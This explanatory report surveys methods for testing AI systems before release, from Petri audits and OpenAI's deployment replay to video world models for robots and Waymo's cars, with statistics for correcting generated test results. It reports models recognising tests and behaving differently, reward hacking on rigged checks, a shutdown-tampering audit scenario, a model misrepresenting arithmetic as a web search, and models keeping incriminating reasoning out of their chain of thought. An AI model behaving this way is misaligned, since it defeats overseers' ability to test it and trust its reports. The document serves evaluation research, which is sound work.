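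Studies agree less about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models, and 24 of them detected tests better than chance. Presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were significant, and the largest increased compliance by 30 points. How well a model detected tests did not reliably predict how much its behaviour changed. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that Claude models misbehave more when their evaluation awareness is reduced, while studies of some other models associate lower awareness with less concerning behaviour. Testers therefore have to make tests harder to recognise, because they can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding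 a fixed amount to the failure rate.

### Realism in Petri

Petri gives the tested model many chances to recognise that it is in a test, because another model invents nearly everything it sees. The tester writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor model uses the seed to write the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the tested model), the user's messages, the list of available tools and whatever those tools return. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. Judge models then score the transcript for many kinds of behaviour.

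Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) distinguishes two kinds of signs that can make a model suspect it is being tested. *Environment-driven* signs come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool results that contradict each other. *Task-driven* signs come from the scenario itself, such as a model suddenly having unusual authority and secret information. A tester can remove the environment-driven signs, but removing the task-driven ones may also remove the situation the test is meant to examine.

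The release added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the system under test and sends it back for rewriting if something looks implausible. The release also included seeds that Anthropic had rewritten by hand. The new versions used specific names and places, left out wording that implied nobody was watching, and introduced the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and less conspicuously.

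Anthropic tried both changes on ten models. For Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced verbalised evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7 per cent, the classifier alone by 37.2 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 40 per cent of audits would still do so in about 21 per cent with both changes. Anthropic expected silent recognition to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much.

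Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some of these models had overlooked the opportunity, which was now surrounded by mundane material. Greater realism can therefore make a model seem better behaved because it missed the chance to misbehave. A tester should count the audits in which the model noticed that it could misbehave, and calculate the failure rate from those.

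### Realistic prompts in unrealistic conversations

Counting how often models remark that they are being tested misses cases where they recognise a test without saying so. Asking a model to rate a single transcript is also unreliable, because models sometimes confidently label real conversations as tests. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore compares transcripts in pairs. A judge model is given one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the test transcript. A rate of 50 per cent means that the judge can't tell them apart.

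A companion project, also from the Anthropic Fellows programme, tried to raise this rate for ordinary chat by improving the user's messages. The researchers had a model write short descriptions of the first messages in many WildChat conversations, then trained two base models to turn each description back into the original message. Instead of training a third base model, Llama 3.1 405B, they gave it many pairs of descriptions and messages in its prompt. A judge found the messages from all three much harder to distinguish from real ones than messages from Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chat model, even when Haiku had also seen many examples. This fits the evidence that preference training narrows what a model writes. All the generators did worse on requests to a coding assistant, which were unlike most of WildChat.

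The researchers then let Petri's auditor call the Llama generator. The auditor described a message, received several versions and sent one to the system under test. They ran ten audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the judge assessed only the first user message, the realism win rate rose from 23 to 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the judge assessed the whole audit, the generator did not improve the win rate.

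The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of cases, down from 21 per cent. But it still cited the harmful scenarios themselves and the tidy story that the conversations followed, in which a user in crisis escalates step by step and seems to probe the model's reasoning systematically.

When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it rarely mentioned a tidy story but often mentioned harmful content. Tidy stories are therefore a real difference between audits and ordinary use, which the auditor could reduce by planning messier conversations. If harmful content also leads the system under test to mistake real conversations for tests, the system will carry some of its test behaviour into them, and a harmful scenario will distort the audit's result less than the judge's comments suggest.

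The study was small, with 50 audits across five scenarios. The judge compared them all with the same 25 real conversations, in which users were in unusual or vulnerable situations. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less of a problem here than in a study of how people see the conversations, because the aim is to learn what models recognise as a test. But the system under test was the older Sonnet 4, and different models treat different things as signs of a test. The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that determined its answer.

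### Real code and real tools

For coding tasks, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. They tested the library on *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The auditor set up a program with a real bug and a check that no repair could pass, and told the model being tested not to change the checks. Across 50 such audits, the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often with the library as without it. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more with it, but the difference could be chance.

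The library helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, the model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and that it could tamper with the shutdown program. With real prompts and code, the realism win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3 per cent. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* addresses such scenarios by generating a detailed and consistent specification of the setting, because current models have little information about how companies oversee the systems they use internally.

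*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* uses extra computation instead. The auditor drafts a message, the system under test criticises its realism, and the auditor revises it. The system under test then chooses whichever version is more realistic, and the process can repeat. Several of these loops can also run in parallel, with the resulting messages compared in a knockout tournament. This tripled the realism win rate for three of four models and roughly halved verbalised awareness of being tested. A second tool, DISH, runs the system under test inside a real coding program such as Claude Code. The system prompt and tools are therefore real, and the auditor controls only the user's messages and the tools' results. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rates on coding tasks, though these were still below 50 per cent. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism,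 Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, Petri 3.0 includes DISH and connects to Bloom.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse when the messages were more realistic, perhaps because gradual, detailed pressure from a user is harder to resist. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better, perhaps because its scenarios had become less harmful. The method also relies on honest criticism from the model being tested, which could deliberately approve messages that reveal they are part of a test.

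### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can avoid most of this by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this, with a method called *Deployment Simulation*:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
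2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step, comparing the forecast with the real rate, is unusual among methods in this field because it shows the tester how wrong the forecast was. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast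 would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

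But a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as replay overall. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8. This is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which they will be. The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, although it finalised the new forecasts before looking at the real rates.

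To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations as well as those of GPT-5.2. If replaying a model's own conversations doesn't reproduce its real rates, the error comes from the simulation, not the choice of conversations. Most of the largest errors were of this kind. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So over these few months, changes in what people asked caused less error than technical mismatches did.

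### Whether models recognise a replay

The team also measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness. The table gives the results for real conversations, replayed ones and three of the traditional tests. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims, and SWE-Bench is a public set of programming tasks.

| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight or grading |
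|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | over 99.9% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Models mentioned tests slightly less often in replayed conversations than in real ones. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors make models suspicious, and that the simulation had fewer such errors.

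These figures probably overstate the advantage of replay over the best generated tests. The traditional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and none was a Petri audit with realism measures. The replay was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model would be continuing its predecessor's. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like real coding sessions seemed. This hardly changed when they replaced up to nine of the final messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did. There is some direct evidence that this works. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test 2.7 times in 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

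### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has the recent conversations, so the team checked whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. Three GPT-5 models each wrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

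Outside testers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, and some graders need it to detect deception. Without it, the average error for kinds of misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but it would be a poor way to choose between two similar models. Its conversations come from ChatGPT, so they may also be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave.

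### Simulated tools

Replay is hardest for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and those files and computers have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' results. The team tested this by predicting GPT-5.5's behaviour from about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. The simulating model had the original session, so that an identical command got an identical result; a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely; a database of past tool calls and their results; and read-only access to network services.

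A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra resources and 49.5 per cent of the time, very close to chance, with all four. The team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge for eight rounds, improving the judge's instructions as well, so a different or stronger judge might still tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at roughly the same rates in the simulation as in real sessions, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic.

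OpenAI now uses the method in its release decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders missed, and replaying more tasks would not reveal it.

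### What replay leaves out

Replaying past conversations misses new kinds of use. If a company gives its chatbot the ability to make payments, no earlier conversation will contain a payment. Users also bring harder tasks to a more capable model. Some existing uses are missing too. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, software that calls the models directly, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

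Rare failures are the second gap. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more frequent than that to be detected, because the automated audit has to pick it out from everything else. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit finds anything that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a frequency of just under 0.003 per cent should appear about 20 times, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most 5 per cent. The assumption about the audit has little support so far, because the only new misbehaviour in the period was calculator hacking, which was fairly common, and the team showed only afterwards that the audit would have caught it.

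A developer could look for rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then reweighting the results. This makes better use of the computing budget, but it can't test situations that no user has yet been in.

The third gap is that the user's later recorded messages may not fit the new model's reply. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form, and the old model answers at once while the new one asks which country the user lives in. The user's next recorded message responds to the old answer, not to the question. The tester can stop after the new model's reply, as OpenAI does, or continue with a simulated user, who will behave differently from real people in the ways that comparisons have found.

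Stopping after one reply can hide failures that build up slowly. If the old model always challenged a user's delusions early on, most of those conversations would have changed course or ended. A new model that goes along with delusions would be tested on its first such reply, but hardly ever on what it says after an hour of agreement. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that using several turns did not meaningfully improve the overall accuracy of the forecasts, but that accuracy depends little on a few long conversations.

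### Choosing between replay and generation

Replay is clearly the better choice for estimating how often a common misbehaviour will occur. It has roughly the right proportions of each kind of request, models seldom recognise it as a test, and the developer can check the forecast after release. Petri and Bloom scores don't measure how often a misbehaviour will occur after release, no matter how realistic the conversations are.

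Testers have to generate conversations for situations that are rare or don't exist yet, such as a model learning that it will be replaced or gaining control of a new tool. However, a clean result from such a test is weak evidence, because models are most likely to recognise these scenarios as tests.

The purpose of a test also affects how a tester should use a fixed amount of computation for generation. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* compared realistic audits with longer audits that had more branches and used similar amounts of computation. The worst branch of the longer audits showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but even the most realistic branch was much easier to recognise as a test. The longer audits would therefore be better for finding failures in current models. A tester who wants to argue that a model has no such failures needs the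 realistic audits, because a model that hides concerning behaviour during tests could pass any audit it recognises.

Developers can also combine the two methods by replaying part of a real coding session and then generating one change, such as a message that reveals a password. The code, the tools and the user's earlier messages are real, so only the change has to be convincing. The tester can then check whether the model misused the password and, by comparing with a run of the same session without the change, whether it became more suspicious.

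## Generated video worlds for robots and cars

Replaying recorded sessions works badly for robots and cars, because once the machine moves differently from the one in the recording, the footage no longer matches what its cameras would show. Engineers have traditionally used physics simulators, which calculate the new view from equations of motion. But *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that somebody has to build every object in such a simulator, and that its simplified physics handles cloth and other soft things poorly. A world model trained on video avoids both problems, though its objects sometimes appear from nowhere, vanish or change shape.

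### A controller inside a generated video

The system under test is a *controller*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. (Roboticists usually call it a policy.) A test in a world model has five steps:

1. The tester supplies a first frame, such as a photograph of a table with a banana and a bowl, and an instruction to put the banana in the bowl.
2. The controller looks at the frame and chooses its next movements.
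3. The world model takes the frame and the movements, and generates what the cameras would record.
4. The controller looks at the new frames and chooses again, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.
5. A person or an AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

In a *closed-loop* test, the controller reacts to the generated frames. In a *replay*, the world model receives movements recorded earlier, and the controller takes no part. Closed-loop tests are harder to get right because, as *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out, an error in the video can change both the apparent result and the controller's next movement. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) concludes that a model which replays movements accurately may still be a poor place to test a controller.

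Errors also build up, because the world model bases each new frame on frames it generated earlier. If each second of video has a 1 per cent chance of containing an impossible event, such as a cup disappearing, an 8-second run has a 92 per cent chance of containing none, but a one-minute run has only a 55 per cent chance. Small errors can also grow. If the cup drifts a centimetre, the controller reaches for the wrong place, which may lead to a situation absent from the world model's training data. *SC3-Eval* (2026) describes such drift as a long-standing problem for learned simulators.

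Some errors in a world model raise a controller's score. If the model tends to show grasps succeeding when they would narrowly miss, an imprecise controller will score as well as a precise one. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a world model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video.

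A developer can unintentionally choose a controller because of a world model's errors. Suppose the developer compares 20 versions that all succeed 60 per cent of the time in reality, and the errors shift each version's score at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will appear to succeed about 79 per cent of the time on average. Training a controller inside the world model makes the problem worse, because training reinforces any movement that scores well, including movements that work only because of an error.

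### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compares a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on recordings of robots at work. Their robot has four cameras, so the model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture.

The team tested eight controllers, all versions of the same Gemini model, on five tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with typing errors and some in other languages. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people marked every video as a success or a failure. The world model ranked the controllers accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were too low. A developer could therefore use the predictions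 to choose a controller, but not to estimate how often it would fail.

The team scored the ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*, which penalises a wrong order more when the real difference is large. If the prediction puts two controllers in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates; otherwise, it is zero. The score is the average of each controller's largest violation.

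Suppose three controllers have real success rates of 80, 60 and 55 per cent, and the world model predicts 50, 30 and 35. The predictions put the second and third controllers in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the largest violation for each is 0.05. The first controller's is 0, and the average is 0.03. If the model instead predicts 50, 30 and 60, the worst controller is ranked first. The largest violations are then 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25, and the average is 0.18.

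A low value can be misleading. Predictions of 8, 6 and 5 per cent would get a perfect score of 0 in this example, although they are far too low. If all the controllers are within 5 percentage points of one another in reality, the measure can't exceed 0.05, even if the predicted order is completely wrong.

The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image-editing model to alter the photograph from the overhead camera, then another version of Veo to produce the three other views. The edits added a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. Afterwards they built the same scenes with real cloths, toys and objects.

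For the best controller, the world model predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials broadly agreed, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates (1 would mean a rising straight line). That is encouraging, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would reach a correlation of 0.86 about 7 per cent of the time. The rank violation also shows that the predicted order was not perfect, and could come from one swapped pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart. The predicted success rates were again too low.

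The videos also showed why the controller failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often went for a more familiar object, such as a banana. The team then compared five controllers under each kind of change. The predictions matched the real results well for the cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, all five controllers did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

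The team lists several limitations. The video model has trouble when the robot touches things, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. The model can't yet generate runs of a minute or more with all four views consistent. People had to score the videos, and generation needs to become more efficient. All eight controllers were also variants of one model, so the study can't show whether the ranking would hold for a controller of a different design.

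### Dangerous scenes tried on real robots

The team also used the world model to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated pairs of a scene and a request, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro discard unsuitable ones. Each scene had to contain a hazard, and working out what was safe had to require both the picture and the request. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those before the robot moves.

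In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could break the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

This is a good use of an imperfect world model, because the video is only used to choose which scenes to test, and the real trial confirms the failure. But the study gives examples and no rates. It doesn't report how often predicted dangers failed to appear on the real robot, or how often the robot behaved dangerously in scenes where the video showed it behaving safely. The second rate matters more for arguing that a controller is safe.

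### Whether the rankings hold for other controllers

An earlier system, *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), ranked four controllers with different designs. Its video model takes as input the signals inside the controller's network just before it produces a movement, rather than the movement itself. This worked much better than two ways of encoding the movements, both of which produced a negative correlation, meaning that better controllers tended to look worse. On three tasks, *WorldEval* had a correlation of 0.94 with results from the real robot, compared with 0.41 for a physics simulator.

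But this method adapts the video model to the controllers under test, so the model would first have to learn the different internal signals of any controller with a new design. When Li and colleagues tested a badly trained controller that raised both of the robot's arms straight up, the video model couldn't interpret it, and the generated video turned into a mosaic. They suggest using such breakdowns as a safety alarm, which could stop a tester from running a broken controller on a real robot. But a mosaic may mean only that the controller is unfamiliar, and a dangerous controller with ordinary signals would not set off the alarm.

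The closest match in 2026 between predicted and real success rates came from replaying recorded robot movements in a world model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six controllers on 90 sessions each, giving the world model only the first frame and the recorded movements. GPT-5 judged the videos, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. However, a replay needs existing recordings, and the recorded movements can reveal the result. A robot that misses an object often goes back for it, while one that has picked it up carries it to the bowl. The test also doesn't check how a controller would react to flaws in the generated video.

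In closed-loop tests, rankings have been more fragile. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compared two versions of a world model, one trained on 200 recordings of robots doing the tasks and the other on 100 of those plus 100 recordings of people doing them. On a task with shoes, the first version ranked two controllers in the wrong order and the second ranked them correctly, so more varied data can help even when the amount stays the same. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the ranking depended on how much computing the tester used for each video. With only two noise-removal steps, some world models reversed the real order of two well-known controllers, Octo and OpenVLA, while others kept it.

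The most thorough comparison, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It ran five controllers inside seven world models on 20 tasks, with 50 runs for each controller and task. The reference was mainly a physics simulator, in which every run was repeated to see how much the results varied by chance. The repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals, while the best world model correlated at 0.60 with the reference and the worst at −0.31.

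| Study | How the test ran | Compared with | Correlation of success rates | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Video from the controller's internal signals | Real robot | 0.94 | 0.044 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Replay | Real robot | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| *DexTouch-WM*, robot recordings only | Closed loop | Real robot | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| *DexTouch-WM*, robots and people | Closed loop | Real robot | 0.84 | 0.017 |
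| Zhang and colleagues, seven world models | Closed loop | Physics simulator | −0.31 to 0.60 | – |

The figures are not directly comparable. Three of the five controllers in WorldFailBench were the same model trained on different amounts of data, so they were probably harder to rank than WorldEval's four designs. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each task, which is stricter than combining tasks as the Veo study did. Still, the repeat runs show that the controllers differed enough to rank reliably.

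World models can also get a success rate right but the causes of failure wrong. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One controller failed while grasping the smallest block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In one world model, those figures were 6 and 46 per cent. A developer who relied on that model would have worked on placing blocks, although the controller failed more often at grasping.

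For a tester, the most worrying result is that world models tend to understate the effect of small changes to a scene. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a controller did much worse in one than in the other, and the world models understated the difference in 95 per cent of comparisons. For example, one controller always picked up a bottle at one angle, but never did when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the controller would do better at the second angle, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

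Most of the evidence suggests that world models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports this for both models it tested, and *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model that showed failed grasps as successes. In a replay test, DreamTrue's extra training aimed at this problem reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The Veo study found the opposite, that tasks looked too hard, so testers can't assume that the error always goes in one direction.

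It remains unclear whether a world model can correctly rank an unfamiliar type of controller. A direct test would be to leave every recording of one type out of the model's training data, then check how the model ranks that type.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

World models seem most useful for situations that are missing from the tester's own data. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo said that its Waymo World Model can generate scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded street with floating furniture. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says that most simulators in the industry learn only from their developers' own driving data, while Genie 3 had already been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos.

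Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the weather or the time of day. The model generates camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

If this works as described, it reduces the missed mass, which for a fleet in sunny cities could include every flood.

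Waymo's published evidence consists of videos and interactive views, which show that the model can produce convincing-looking scenes of kinds missing from the fleet's data. Waymo has also said that its cars drive billions of miles in virtual worlds and that the new model is highly realistic. But the announcement has no figures comparing generated scenes with real ones, or for how often a car behaves the same way in both. Waymo could measure this for ordinary streets, since it has recordings of them.

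The lidar data deserve particular caution. Ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the model has to infer an elephant's lidar returns from what it learned about other things. How the scene responds also matters. If the elephant looks perfect but never steps in front of the car, the scene tests little beyond whether the car recognises an elephant.

### Checking a scene with no real counterpart

Nobody can compare a generated tornado with the same tornado in reality, but testers can check parts of such a scene in other ways.

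The Veo team physically built the scene after generating it. This is the strongest check, but it is practical only for small, safe scenes, and a table with a soft toy on it is not very different from the tables in the training data.

Another approach is to check the video against rules that hold in any scene. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether objects keep their shape, size and colour, and whether they stay the same after passing behind something. For falling and sliding objects, a program tracks the motion and tests whether it fits simple physics. These checks need no real video of the scene, but a video can pass them and still show the wrong result. In a pilot study, the model that did best on physical consistency passed 93 per cent of the checks, yet it showed success for more than a third of the movements that should have failed.

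Yang and colleagues call this *optimism bias*. To measure it, they take a movement that succeeds and spoil it, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, while keeping the first frame the same. They know the right result without a real recording, because an object will fall if the robot lets go of it. The bias was widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models did not reliably follow movements better. They suggest that the training data causes the bias, since robot recordings mostly show successes and researchers often remove the failures.

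The same idea would work for cars. If a car brakes twice as hard from the same speed, it should stop in half the distance, whether or not there is an elephant ahead. A world model that fails this check on an ordinary street shouldn't be trusted to simulate driving in a tornado. Passing is weaker evidence that it can be trusted there, because water or debris on the road changes how a car brakes.

A world model can partly check its own output. The model in *SC3-Eval* predicts video from movements and can also infer the movements from the video. If the inferred movements differ from the original ones, the video has probably not followed the controller. This check would catch an arm that moves the wrong way, but it could miss a cup that behaves impossibly while the arm moves correctly.

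Finally, a tester could check how well a generative model produces conditions it has never seen by withholding recordings of a known condition. Waymo, for example, could leave all its recordings of snow out of the training data, generate snowy streets, and compare them with the withheld recordings. Unrealistic snow would be a clear warning that generated tornadoes may be unrealistic too, though realistic snow would not prove that the tornadoes are accurate.

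### What happened when the streets flooded

One of the unusual scenes in Waymo's announcement soon happened on a real road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web reports that the water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles and restricted where and when they could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

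Despite the restrictions, Waymo's cars again drove onto flooded roads during storms, and one stopped in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported in May. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before the weather service sent out a flash flood advisory, one of the signals the company uses. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company paused service in the city on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, it paused rides in the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

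These incidents show that Waymo's ability to generate a flooded street doesn't guarantee that its cars can handle one. They don't show that the generated floods were unrealistic. Waymo has not published whether it tested its cars on flooded roads in the world model, or what it found. It may have tested only still water on quiet streets, like the one in its announcement, or found the fault and not yet fixed it.

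To reveal the fault, a simulation would have had to get the water's depth right and show the car losing control if it drove in. Realistic pictures of water would not have been enough, because the car did notice the water in April. If the world model had an optimism bias like those in robotics, the simulated car might have driven through safely and passed the test.

Pausing the service deals with the problem differently, by removing flooded streets from the deployment distribution. This needs no generator, but it works only if the company learns of the flood in time.

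Waymo now has real recordings of its cars on flooded roads. It could start the world model from a frame just before the water and see whether the same software repeats the mistake. Each comparison would be a paired trial, and testers can use even a few of these to correct the success rates a generator predicts.

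## Estimating real performance from generated tests and a few real trials

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials and in 2,650 of 5,000 generated ones. Pooling all 5,100 results gives a success rate of 53 per cent with a margin of error of only 1.4 points, but this estimate is almost certainly wrong. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that treating generated samples as real ones leads to incorrect confidence intervals like this one. Using only the real trials gives the right answer on average, but with a margin of 9 points. The tester can use both sets of results if the real trials are paired, meaning that the tester also runs a generated version of each real case.

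### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses a few trusted results to correct many doubtful ones. For example, astronomers can have people classify a few galaxies and a computer classify many more, then use the galaxies that both classified to correct the computer's total.

For a robot, let Y be the real outcome of a case (1 for success, 0 for failure) and f the outcome of the generated version. The tester runs n pairs, and another N cases in the generated version only. Then:

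estimate = average of f over the N generated trials + average of Y − f over the n pairs

If 52 of the 100 generated versions succeed, compared with 70 of the real ones, the correction is 18 points. The estimate is 53 + 18, or 71 per cent. This estimate is right on average, however bad the generator is, if the pairs and the other generated trials are both random samples of the cases the robot will meet in use. The same method could correct the success rates in the Veo study, which were too low.

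The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

With thousands of generated trials, the second term is tiny. An estimate from the real trials alone would have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the generated trials help only if Y − f varies less from case to case than Y does.

### Agreement case by case

Suppose that 50 of the 52 generated successes are in cases where the real robot also succeeded. Then the robot succeeded only in reality in 20 cases and only in the generated version in 2. The real result minus the generated result is 1 for those 20 cases, −1 for those 2 and 0 for the other 78, so its variance is 0.22 − 0.18², or 0.188. The variance of the estimate is 0.188/100 + 0.25/5,000, or 0.00193. Real trials alone have a variance of 0.21 per trial, so matching that estimate without the 5,000 generated trials would take 0.21/0.00193, or about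 109 real trials, which is only nine more than the 100 used here.

With a better generator, the robot succeeds in 60 of the generated versions, and in 59 of those it also succeeded in the real trial. The variance of the difference between real and generated outcomes falls to 0.11, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 183 real trials alone.

The table adds two more generators. The last column is for a refinement described below.

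| Generated successes in 100 pairs | Also succeeded in reality | Error in the average | Worth in real trials | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50 | 18 points too low | 109 | 153 |
| 60 | 59 | 10 points too low | 183 | 228 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 points too low | 127 | 172 |
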